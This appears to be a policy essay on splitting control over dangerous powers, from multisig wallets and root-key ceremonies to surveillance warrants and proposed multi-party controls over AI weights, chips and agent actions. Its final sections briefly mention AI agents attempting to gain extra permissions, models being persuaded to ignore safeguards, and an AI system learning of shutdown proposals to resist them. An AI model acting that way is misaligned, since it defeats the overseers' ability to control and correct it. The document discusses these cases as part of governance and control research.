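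Bybit's signers had separate hardware devices for their keys, but Communications of the ACM reports that they approved the transaction without checking its full details on those devices. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security* recommends that signers check the raw data instead of relying on the display. The advice is sound but hard to follow several times a day, because the raw data is mostly long strings of letters and digits. A better arrangement would give each key-holder a device, from a different supplier, that translates the data into a plain sentence and refuses to sign anything it can't translate. This costs more than sharing one supplier. heise online's *Biggest theft in history* describes Safe as free software otherwise used by amateurs, and reports that the people responsible at Bybit apparently knew the risk.

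The wallet also required only three signatures to hand over control of the whole wallet, the same number as for a routine transfer. If a change of control had required more signatures and a day's delay, somebody might have noticed it in time. The distinction between routine and major changes also matters for AI enforcement, where a judge might see "monthly address update" on a screen and sign a file that adds a new category of suspect or replaces the judge's own key.

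### Six eyes on a payment

Citibank made a similar mistake in August 2020, though no hackers were involved. It was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and needed to send the lenders some interest. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the bank's software by default sent any payment entered into it out of the bank. Staff failed to override this properly for the principal, the sum Revlon had borrowed, so Citibank repaid the loan with its own money. The transfer had passed a "six-eye" check, in which three people approve each payment.

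The bank discovered the error the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A trial court let them keep it. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022, partly because the loan was not due until 2023, according to Mayer Brown (2022). Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) records that Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December. As Vinson & Elkins notes, the dispute also led banks to add terms about mistaken payments to standard loan agreements, though these terms make mistakes easier to undo rather than less likely.

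The approvers had to realise that leaving a setting unchanged would send the principal out of the bank. A screen showing the total about to be sent would probably have helped more than a fourth approver.

Citigroup, the bank's parent, made another error in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of sending $280. A payments employee and the official who checked the transaction both missed it, according to Fortune (2025). A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed the payment a few hours later. The third employee was looking at different information from the first two, which also seems to be what makes a second checker useful in hospitals.

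Banks can tolerate mistakes like these because they can usually get the money back, if necessary by going to court. Police who detain someone by mistake can release them, but can't undo the time they spent in a cell.

### An election that nobody could count

Members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of people who study codes, voted online between October 17 and November 16, 2025, to fill seven posts. The software encrypted the ballots so that only the three members of the election committee, acting together as trustees, could unlock the result. One trustee lost a key, and the society announced that the result was technically impossible to obtain. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in the announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reproduced in *When your security is too secure*.

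The society had required all three trustees so that no two could collude to read people's votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, it evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. But if each trustee had a 2% chance of losing a key, an election that needed all three keys would fail about 6% of the time, while one that needed any two would fail about 0.1% of the time.

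The society reran the vote from November 21 to December 20. Turner reports that it lowered the threshold to two of three, introduced clearer written procedures and replaced the trustee who had lost the key with Michel Abdalla. IACR (2025) lists Abdalla as the sitting president, whose own term was among those expiring. There is no sign that he misused the position, and he could not have decrypted anything alone, but he would have needed help from only one other trustee instead of two. A scholarly society can probably accept that, but it would be worrying if a government lowered a threshold and gave one of the keys to a minister.

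A 3-of-3 rule also lets any key-holder block an action by losing a key, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the loss was deliberate. In an enforcement system, this might help an official who is too frightened to refuse an order openly. A spare key would protect the system against accidental losses but take away that excuse.

### The key to the internet's directory

The Domain Name System translates website names into the numeric addresses that computers use. Since 2010 its top level, the root zone, has carried digital signatures that help computers detect forged answers. The signatures depend on a single root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key as part of a set of duties known as IANA.

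IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside volunteers to activate the equipment that holds the key. The volunteers must come from separate organisations and must not be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. If the equipment fails, five of the seven people who hold recovery shares can help restore the key from encrypted backups. The holders must prove every year that they still have their shares. Two sites, in California and Virginia, each have spare equipment.

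About four times a year, the volunteers and staff meet to sign the next three months' keys. They follow a published script in front of outside witnesses, and people can interrupt if something worries them. Members of the public can attend in small numbers or watch online, as they could at the 59th ceremony in November 2025 (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*). The policy lists the PIN for the volunteers' smart cards, 11223344. The protection comes from the safes and the people watching, so the public PIN is not a weakness as the Minuteman missiles' eight zeros were.

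On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in California were replacing the locks on the safes when one lock failed and its safe would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, and the drilling set off the lock's defences against burglars. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the volunteers, says that three of the volunteers managed to stay in town. The ceremony took place on the evening of February 15. Internet users noticed nothing, because the ceremony was preparing keys for April onwards and the Virginia site was available if the drilling failed (IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020)). *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), a presentation by the head of IANA, calls drilling the safe one of the worst cases that planners had considered. This was the first test of their written plan on this safe.

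The pandemic posed a harder test two months later, when it stopped the volunteers from travelling. The operators could not wait for travel to resume, because the root's signatures expire. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). A system that stops unless enough people keep renewing it can fail when they cannot meet.

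IANA considered drilling open the volunteers' boxes or having them send in their access keys. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the credentials without the volunteers present would "shatter confidence" in the model. Four of the seven volunteers sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles and took part by video. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its affiliate. They signed nine months of keys instead of three, and the ceremony went smoothly.

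### Who could have acted alone

The volunteers' independence therefore has limits. Their smart cards stay in ICANN's safe, and each volunteer takes home only a metal key to a deposit box (RIPE NCC, 2020). ICANN had already drilled open the boxes of two volunteers who resigned. Davies says that the facilities could operate in a disaster without the usual minimum of volunteers, and that before 2020 nobody had clearly defined what counted as a disaster.

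ICANN's design is mainly meant to prevent *undetected* use of the key, because IANA can replace a key that it knows someone has misused. But replacement is slow. The root switched to a new key on October 11, 2026, only the second change since 2010, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. IANA had hoped to do this in 2021, but the pandemic and then ageing hardware delayed it, according to a timeline from NOG.fi. Network operators also decide which root key their machines trust, so they could stop accepting ICANN's key if ICANN openly abused it. People on a police watch list have no similar way to reject the police's authority.

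| System | Approvals required | Who held the keys | How the owner could get around the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | Sky Mavis held four and could use a fifth | Use the old permission |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 of 6 | Presumably all staff | Instruct or replace staff |
| Citibank, 2020 | 3 | People working for the bank | Instruct or replace them |
| IACR election, 2025 | 3 of 3, then 2 of 3 | Election committee | Choose compliant trustees before the vote |
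| Root key | 3 of 7 | Unaffiliated volunteers | Drill the boxes, probably in public view |

These owners mostly wanted their controls to work. Sky Mavis was horrified to find that it could supply five signatures, but a security ministry might be pleased and keep the discovery secret. The ministry could also abuse procedures meant for accidents. It could use a spare key, kept in case a judge falls ill, to replace a judge who refuses, or it could declare a disaster and open the judge's deposit box under the recovery procedure. If it supplied the judges' screens, it could mislead the judges as the hackers misled Bybit's executives.

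A court could guard against some of this by buying its own signing devices, leaving the spare key with the legislature, and having the law define an emergency in advance. It would still need someone outside the ministry to notice if officials drilled the box open anyway.

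## Divided control in state surveillance and enforcement

Governments have divided some surveillance powers among several officials, even though security services have more reason than banks to get around their own controls. These arrangements cover wiretapping, hacking and facial recognition, which resemble AI enforcement much more than missiles or bank payments do, but none of them divides every power over an AI system.

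### The two halves of a Clipper key

In the early 1990s, US officials feared that cheap encryption would stop the police from understanding phone calls they could legally intercept. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced a voluntary programme built around the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt calls strongly, but according to ACM (1994), a society of computer scientists, the government would keep the keys "in escrow". The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) traces the use of the word "escrow" in cryptography to the Clipper plan.

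*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, described the system in September 1994. Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it for the government as an outside expert, so they were not neutral. Each chip had its own permanent key. A computer in a secure facility generated the key and two components that could be combined to produce it. One component went to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the other to a computing division of the Treasury. One component alone revealed nothing about the key.

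If investigators with a wiretap order found that a call was encrypted, a special processor would read the chip's serial number from data sent with the call. The investigators would give both agents the number and a certificate of their legal authority, and a government attorney would confirm that the wiretap was authorised. Officers from each agency would then bring their component of the key on a disk and load it into the processor, which would rebuild the key and decrypt the call. Because the investigators held the processor and the agents held the components, neither group could decrypt the call alone.

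This would have been a serious obstacle for a corrupt detective, but the split controlled the release of the key much better than what happened afterwards. The chip's key never changed, so police who had it could in principle decrypt any call the phone had made or would make, even after the wiretap order expired. They were supposed to erase the key by the end of the authorised period and send both agents a confirmation. A later version of the processor was meant to erase it automatically.

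Critics objected that the arrangement was not a separation of powers. Both agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the police who wanted the keys, and the president could dismiss the heads of both departments. The attorney general set the procedures for releasing keys and could change them without warning. The National Research Council explains that in ordinary escrow, the parties can see all the terms and the law imposes duties on the agent. A Clipper user did not negotiate the terms or choose the agents.

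A judge normally had to approve the wiretap but had no key component to withhold, just as Ukraine's president had no code to withhold in 1992. The agents relied on the government's certificate, so a false certificate might have led them to release a key without any court knowing.

Later schemes moved the keys elsewhere. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* includes one that used commercial escrow agents, and *It Came From Planet Clipper* recounts the Clinton administration's attempt to replace the chip with escrow in software. Other proposals would give a share of the key to a court. This would be a real improvement, because a federal judge has life tenure and the police could not decrypt anything by misleading two government offices. But the court would have to guard its share against thieves and have someone available at night. It would do better to keep its share and take part in each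 decryption, as key-holders do in threshold signing, than to hand the share over. The police would then lose access when the order expired, and no one would have to trust them to erase a key.

Researchers also found that the Clipper scheme could be evaded. The chip was defunct by 1996. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists the usual explanations for the end of key escrow: the spread of cryptographic knowledge, legal challenges, conflict over legislation and companies' fear of losing business abroad. It adds that scholars have done little to establish how much each mattered.

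### Britain's double lock

In Britain, a minister and a judge must both approve intrusive warrants, such as one to intercept someone's messages. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the minister must first conclude that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. This is called the double lock. For some police hacking warrants, a chief officer takes the minister's place.

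The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions using the principles that courts apply to government decisions, rather than deciding the case afresh. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the head of the system, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide, but cannot try one commissioner after another. In an emergency the minister can issue a warrant immediately, and a commissioner has three working days to confirm or end it. This deals fairly well with the always/never dilemma, because the emergency warrant expires unless the commissioner confirms it.

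The commissioners are also more independent than Clipper's escrow agents. The prime minister appoints them on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister, and normally needs a vote of both Houses of Parliament to remove a commissioner during their three-year term. However, commissioners can be reappointed, and one who hopes for another term may be reluctant to annoy the government.

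The double lock is a legal rule, and no secret code enforces it. An agency that hacked a phone after the commissioner refused approval would be breaking the law, but the commissioner could not physically stop it.

### Thirteen refusals

The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), published by the commissioner's office (IPCO), gives the official statistics. It was still the newest report on IPCO's *Annual Reports* list in August 2026. Public authorities made 363,656 authorisations in 2024, but about 95% were for communications data, such as records of who called whom, and these generally do not need a judge's approval. The refusal rate is meaningful only for requests that commissioners considered and had the power to refuse.

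| Request considered by a commissioner, 2024 | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Interception of a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking of a target's equipment | 3,036 | 8 |
| Keeping material covered by lawyer-client privilege | 144 | 3 |
| Class warrants for bulk personal datasets | 90 | 1 |
| Other categories with both figures | 886 | 0 |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 |

Commissioners therefore refused about one in 555 of these requests. Some of the requests, such as those from police to bug a home, do not need a minister's approval, so the total covers slightly more than the double lock. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) describes refusals as few in 2023 too, as in earlier years.

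The commissioners may be a rubber stamp. They hear only from the agency, because telling the target would defeat the purpose of the warrant, and they review a decision a minister has already made. A judge who has approved hundreds of similar requests may read the next one less carefully.

The other reading is that agencies prepare better applications because they know a judge will read them. In 2024, commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases before deciding. In most of these, the agency supplied enough information or revised its application, and the commissioner approved it. Agencies also brief commissioners in advance about unusual requests. They may therefore revise or drop weak applications before these can be counted as refusals.

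The total alone cannot settle the question. If 1% of the requests were unjustified as first submitted, that is about 72 requests, and the commissioners could have caught them all with their 13 refusals and 93 requests for clarification. If 10% were unjustified, that is more than 700, and the commissioners must have approved most of them without a query.

The differences between categories are more informative. Commissioners refused eight hacking warrants but only one interception warrant, although they considered almost the same number of each. If both kinds were equally likely to be refused, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Commissioners also refused 2% of requests to keep privileged legal material, nearly twelve times the overall rate. Commissioners who approved requests automatically would not produce these differences. The numbers are small, but together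 with the revised applications they suggest that the review has some effect. They are much weaker evidence of how commissioners would treat a government determined to spy on its opponents.

Canada's intelligence commissioner performs a similar review. According to The Canadian Press (2026), he considered 14 ministerial authorisations in 2025, approving 13 in full and one in part. He said the agencies had made adjustments or supplied more information in response to his decisions, which also create a public record of his concerns. Such a record lets outsiders judge a reviewer by the changes agencies make as well as by the number of refusals.

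### What the commissioners see and who pays them

An independent judge may still depend on the government for information. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give the commissioner certain documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (July 2026) announced the results of an inquiry into how MI5, the domestic security service, came to give false evidence to the High Court and to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. The evidence concerned a legal case about an agent, not a warrant application, but MI5 also supplies the facts in its own warrant applications.

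The commissioner also depends on the government for money. The home secretary, who signs many of the warrants, allocated IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, although applications for communications data had risen by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. One key-holder therefore sets the other's budget, a dependence Madison wanted to avoid. The law does require the home secretary to provide staff and facilities, after consulting the commissioner, so she could not openly abolish the check by giving it nothing.

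IPCO has begun to prepare for AI. In 2024 it defined which systems it would examine, including tools that help write warrant applications or analyse intercepted data, and AI features inside ordinary office software. It also has a panel of technical experts who join inspections. IPCO was also exploring AI for its own work, though it has said it will not let AI tools make its decisions.

IPCO hopes its warrant system will eventually join a government-wide process with integrated systems, to reduce duplicated work. This would save time and probably prevent some clerical errors. But if a minister and a judge read an application through the same software, a single fault could mislead both, as happened to Bybit's executives.

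### Apple's two-jurisdiction rule

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos that Americans uploaded to iCloud. Before each upload, the phone would reduce the photo to a digital fingerprint and compare it with a database of fingerprints of known abuse images. Child-safety organisations would supply the database, which Apple would encrypt so users could not read it.

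Critics immediately asked what would stop a government from adding other pictures, such as a protest poster, and using Apple to find everyone who had a copy. Apple answered that the database would contain only entries supplied by at least two child-safety organisations operating in jurisdictions under different governments. One government acting alone could not add an image. Apple also planned to publish a fingerprint of the whole database so that people could check that their phone had the same version as everyone else's.

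Secret sharing added another limit. Each matching photo would carry one share of a key, and Apple could rebuild the key and see the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then review them before reporting anyone. Because the shares were attached to photos rather than divided among people, the threshold protected users from accidents more than from a conspiracy. If each innocent photo had a one-in-a-million chance of matching by mistake, about 1% of accounts with 10,000 photos would have at least one false match, but hardly any would reach 30, provided the mistakes were independent. A government looking for readers of a banned book could get past the threshold by adding pictures of 30 of its pages to the database.

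A government that wanted to add other images to the database of abuse images would still have needed a second government's help. Critics pointed out that countries that share intelligence might each press an organisation to submit the same images. The rule would also grow weaker as more organisations joined, because any two in different countries could supply an entry. The number of possible pairs rises from one with two organisations to 45 with ten, if each is in a different country. Requiring more organisations to agree would help, but some genuine abuse images would drop out of the database.

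Like the dual-key missiles, the rule still divided control more deeply than Clipper did, because no president could dismiss another country's officials. But Apple chose the organisations and wrote the software, so the rule depended on Apple's willingness to keep it. Apple promised to refuse demands to add other material, but its critics expected governments to pass laws requiring it to comply. Under a single world government, there would be no second jurisdiction.

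Apple paused the plan in September 2021, after security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected, and abandoned it in December 2022. Nobody therefore knows whether the two-jurisdiction rule would have withstood pressure from a determined government.

### Two people to confirm a face

The European Union's AI Act contains a two-person rule for AI enforcement. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features, usually from a distance. It does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the amended text, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

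Requiring two reviewers to confirm each match could prevent some wrongful arrests, even if the reviewers aren't fully independent. Suppose a camera system checks 100,000 passers-by and wrongly matches 100 of them to a watch list. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, one reviewer working alone would confirm 20, while two reviewers whose errors had a correlation of 0.4 would both confirm about ten.

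The rule requires only limited independence between the two people. *Recital 73*, the Act's explanatory note on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the system's operator, and it suggests that automatic log entries could be enough to record their checks. Two officers on the same shift could therefore look at the same pair of photos and each press a button. This would help catch a bad match, but neither officer has to consider whether the person belongs on the watch list.

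The requirement also has a large exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. These are the uses in which a mistaken identification is most likely to end in detention. A police chief cannot waive the rule alone, whereas the US Department of Homeland Security decided for itself how to classify ELITE. But a government with a parliamentary majority could exempt its own police, though the exemption should at least be visible and opponents could challenge it in court.

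The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it for this group of systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A police force could therefore use an existing system for several more years without a second reviewer, even in a country that makes no exception. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

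Another part of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, is closer to a separation of powers. Before police use live facial recognition in a public place for one of the few permitted purposes, a court or an independent administrative authority must authorise it. In an urgent case the police can start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours, and if refused, they must stop and delete the results. The court or authority decides whether the police may search for someone, while the two reviewers under Article 14(5) check only whether the system identified the right person. An enforcement system needs both checks, because police could use even a perfectly accurate system to search for people they should not be looking for.

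### The off switch in the electricity meter

A dangerous command can be limited in ways other than requiring extra approvals. In 2010 the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria considered Britain's plan to replace 47 million energy meters with smart meters that suppliers could turn off remotely. *Who controls the off switch?*, a post on their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that energy companies wanted to move customers who had not paid to prepayment without having to get court orders.

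In *Who controls the off switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria feared that an attacker could take over the central control system, cut the power to millions of homes and change the keys in their electricity meters so that nobody could restore the supply. They also raised the possibility of political misuse, though they saw no immediate threat of it. The government planned to route all communications with the meters through one centre, which could let it cut off individual households, perhaps to punish them for missing an energy-saving target.

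Anderson and Fuloria borrowed the idea of shared control from nuclear command systems but applied it mainly to recovery. If hackers stole one company's key, another company could take over its meters and restore the supply. But a thief with the second company's key could use the same power to spread the attack. They therefore suggested that a takeover should need several companies, or one company and the regulator. They did not propose a second signature for every ordinary command to switch off a meter.

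For ordinary commands, Anderson and Fuloria relied more on delay. A meter would notify the customer of a planned move to prepayment and wait perhaps 14 days before making it. An attacker who tried to disconnect millions of homes this way would trigger millions of warnings about two weeks before the homes lost power. Emergency power cuts could not wait that long, so Anderson and Fuloria proposed that companies raise prices sharply during shortages instead of disconnecting anyone, which would largely remove the need for the dangerous command. A customer with an empty prepayment meter could also press a red button for a small reserve of electricity.

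They suggested limiting how many meters could be taken over each day. The regulator's key could sit inside equipment that normally allowed only a few thousand takeovers a day. At 5,000 a day, a thief with every necessary key could take over 70,000 meters in two weeks, or about 0.15% of Britain's 47 million. Unlike extra key-holders, a rate limit reduces the damage even from a common-cause failure. But rescuing the four million customers of a hacked company at that rate would take more than two years, so the regulator would need a way to raise the limit in an emergency, and an attacker would try to use it.

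Another safeguard was a backup key, which might stay in a bank vault until the regulator applied to a court for its release. This gave a judge control over an exceptional power without requiring a court to approve millions of routine commands.

Rate limits and delays would suit AI enforcement for the same reason. A cap of 100 names a day would have cut the Xinjiang platform's weekly list from 24,412 names to 700, and officials would have had to choose whom to pursue first. The cap would do little to protect a few hundred opposition politicians, because the government could put them at the top of the list, so they would still need a judge with the power to refuse.

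A mandatory delay would work much better for changes to the system than for individual searches, where it would give suspects time to escape. If adding a category of suspects or replacing a key-holder took effect only after 14 days' public notice, a court or legislature would have time to intervene, and ordinary searches could continue meanwhile.

The location of these controls matters as much as the limits they set. The 14-day clock and the red button would be inside a meter in the customer's home, where a supplier could not easily reset them by hand but might reset them with a software update. A ministry that runs an AI system in its own data centre would also control the clock and the counter. Someone outside the ministry would have to enforce a cap of 100 names a day for it to hold, such as a phone company that answered only 100 requests for location data a day.

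## Designs for splitting control of AI systems

A phone company can limit what a ministry learns because the ministry needs the company's data, but limiting an AI system is harder when the ministry owns the computers and has a copy of the model. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed requiring someone else's consent to decrypt the model weights, run the chips, issue an order, change the model, stop it or read its logs. Most of these designs are meant to stop thieves, rogue employees or rival states, so they would need changes to restrain the government that runs the system.

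### Locking the weights

Encrypting a model's weights makes them useless to anyone without the key. Protecting them is harder while the model runs, because the chip has to work with the decrypted numbers. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design in which the developer encrypts the weights with a random key, then locks that key so that only one device running one approved program can unlock it. A protected part of the chip checks the program's identity, and the model does not load unless it matches. If it does, the chip passes the key to its decryption hardware by a route that the main processor cannot reach.

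A thief who copied the encrypted file to another computer could not run the model, because the key is locked to the original device. But the developer creates the key alone and could lock another copy of it to any other device. Ingemarsson and Simmons would have called this arrangement "autocratic". If a court and a ministry each supplied part of the key, neither could load the model on a new machine alone. The court's consent would still be needed only to load the model, unless the chip required it again at regular intervals.

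Other designs tie a model more closely to its hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes using tiny physical differences between chips as an identity check, or building the weights permanently into the silicon. Building in the weights would prevent anyone from copying the model as a file, but it would also make the model hard to correct. If a court found that the model was misidentifying people, it would have to order new chips.

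*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed rules about who must consent. It is a first draft of a standard for AI companies that want to withstand the world's most capable spy agencies. It requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. For operations on the weights, at least one must have the highest of five clearance levels. Companies would enforce this with split cryptographic keys or approval software, and two cleared people would have to be present in the secure areas at all times.

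The draft also limits how fast data can physically leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights took up 2 terabytes and the outgoing link carried 1 megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days of continuous use. The limit would hold even if both custodians were corrupt, provided they could not replace the link.

The SL5 rule works like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons and has the same limit. It stops one employee from stealing the model, but both custodians answer to the company, whose chief executive could order them to hand the model to a security ministry. The custodians would need to belong to separate institutions to divide power over the model.

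Current chips are not ready for this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and that commercial protections do not cover physical attacks. A ministry that owns the building can attack the hardware for as long as it likes. A tamper-proof module for model weights still has to be designed and built. The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it eighth in importance among the field's priorities.

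In 2020, Critch and Krueger suggested a more radical division, which they called "shareable execution control". In the simplest form, several users must enter passwords before a program runs. Because someone might break the cryptography, they also raised the possibility of physically dividing a trained system's components among the stakeholders. Every answer could then require each party's consent, though the system would presumably run more slowly. They imagined two rival institutes giving each other some control over how each uses a new technology. Neither institute could dismiss the other's key-holder, as with the British and American officers at the Thor missile sites.

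None of these locks affects a copy that someone decrypted earlier. A ministry without the key could also train its own model or download one whose weights are public.

### Licences for chips

One design puts the control in chips, which are easier to count than copies of a file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes chips that would start a very large training run only after several parties had signed it. These parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme cases.

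The Minuteman missile, which needs two votes to launch, is a closer precedent for splitting control of AI systems than the permissive action link (PAL). PALs have been cited as a precedent and described as systems that need several authorised people, but a PAL does not itself require a second person.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that giving many parties a veto could give each one enormous power, because any of them could block useful research or demand something in return for allowing it. The parties would also need to know what they were approving, although the details might be trade secrets. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to show that a training run stays below a limit.

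In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested that AI chips should need regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running. The bodies could then stop the chips by not signing. If each signature covered every chip in the world, the bodies could not single out a country they disliked, but they also could not stop one abusive police force without stopping everyone else's chips.

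*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes more adaptable hardware, known as FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitored the data and instructions going in and out. Tampering with the enclosure would erase its secret keys and might also destroy the chip. The second processor could enforce rules set by the chip's owner, a group of states or anyone in between, and it could block the chip unless someone installed an update every few months.

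A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), sets out a simple way to control those rules, in which every major state or bloc on a fixed list would have to sign any change to them. If they could not agree, a majority could extend the existing rules, so that one state could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Letting any single state grant an extension would be risky, because a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

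Some of FlexHEG's safeguards protect chip owners from governments, which is the opposite of what AI enforcement needs. For example, a licence from any one of several states might be enough to keep a chip running. Suppose five states issue licences and each would independently refuse an abusive ministry 90% of the time. The ministry would have a 41% chance of success if it needed only one licence, but a 0.001% chance if it needed all five.

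Another proposed safeguard, a sort of bill of rights for users, would always let small groups of chips run anything. A police force could use the same right to run a face-matching program. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised systems that need little computing power can be dangerous, so controls on the largest clusters would miss much of what the police might want to do. Old chips without the locks would also keep working.

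### Approving an order

The most mature system comes from ordinary computer administration. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes how a large cloud company controls more than 20 AI agents that help run its network. An agent can inspect core equipment but can change it only through a procedure that people wrote and tested in advance. Several people must approve each of the riskiest changes, and an agent cannot start the request.

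In eight months the system allowed no unauthorised changes and blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra permissions. It refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. This is good evidence that software can enforce such rules with tolerable disruption. The results are little help in judging whether the rules could restrain the owner, because the approvers and the people who write the rules all work for the same company.

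The company's system also treats reading data as fairly safe and changing things as dangerous, but in policing, reading can be the main harm. An agent could look up where every journalist slept last night without changing anything, so an enforcement system would need approvals for searches as well as arrests.

Military proposals address the speed at which AI systems act. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, Burak Oktenli argues that the check on a system's authority should sit outside the model, because an adversary who can persuade a model that a hostile task is legitimate can probably also persuade it to ignore its safeguards. The system would wait for a fixed time before a serious action and abort unless authorisation arrived. Low-risk actions such as collecting more sensor data could go ahead without approval, but a strike near civilian infrastructure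 would need a human's explicit consent. This design strengthens the commander's control of the weapon without dividing that control with anyone else.

Forethought comes closer to dividing control. In 2025 it suggested requiring several officials to approve some military orders, and its 2026 list of ideas adds a limit on how much autonomous force one person can command. This limit doesn't require a second person to approve each use. If nobody could command more than 50 armed drones, a coup that needed 5,000 would require at least 100 willing commanders. Forethought also mentions geofencing, which stops a weapon from operating outside a set area and could keep it away from a parliament building.

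Officials without the key to an order could still ask the model for advice and carry out the action themselves, but that would take more people, some of whom might object.

### Changing the model or its key-holders

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), another part of the FlexHEG series, includes a short program for approving software updates. The device computes a digital fingerprint of the new software and checks each signature against a list of authorised signers. It counts each signer only once and accepts the update if at least k of them have signed.

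An accepted update can also change the list of key-holders or k, the number of signatures required. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, three key-holders could approve an update that removed the other two. The FlexHEG design allows different thresholds for different changes, so an enforcement system could require three signatures for a bug fix and all five to replace a key-holder. The unanimity rule would need an exception for a key-holder who had died, and a government would be tempted to use that exception to remove a living key-holder it found inconvenient.

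The police could also make a general-purpose model behave very differently without changing its weights, by giving it new instructions or a new watch list, or by lowering the score at which officers visit someone's home. The rules for approving changes have to cover these too. The FlexHEG design would let a smaller majority adjust a setting within a fixed range. Two key-holders might move the visiting score between 85 and 95, for instance, while three would have to approve anything lower. Without the fixed range, two key-holders could take the score from 90 to 50 in eight small steps.

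*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. A supermajority of a civilian board would have to approve each new model before training, after the first stage of training and before internal use. The board would also vote before the model gained access to new systems or data. The vote on access would matter most for policing, because connecting an existing model to a city's cameras could turn it into a surveillance tool without retraining.

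Congress would give the board its authority. One model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from the same party. The proposed board would be more independent than two custodians at one company, but it would hold no cryptographic key, so the computers would not stop the project's engineers from ignoring a vote.

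### Stopping the system and reading its logs

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run if they saw an extreme and imminent danger, much as any worker in some factories can stop the production line. Increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would have the final say. The president could also order a halt, but the data centre would have no outside connection, so a designated person inside would have to carry out the order. All requests to pause would go through that person, who could delay them all by refusing to act. It would be safer to give several people the means to stop the machines.

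Critch and Krueger point out that a committee overseeing a powerful AI system needs to discuss it in private. A member might hesitate to propose shutting it down if the system could learn of a failed proposal and make the next attempt harder. In a police state, the people running the system could pose the same problem. A ministry that can track phones could see that a judge had started meeting opposition legislators, and act before the judge and legislators used their stop keys.

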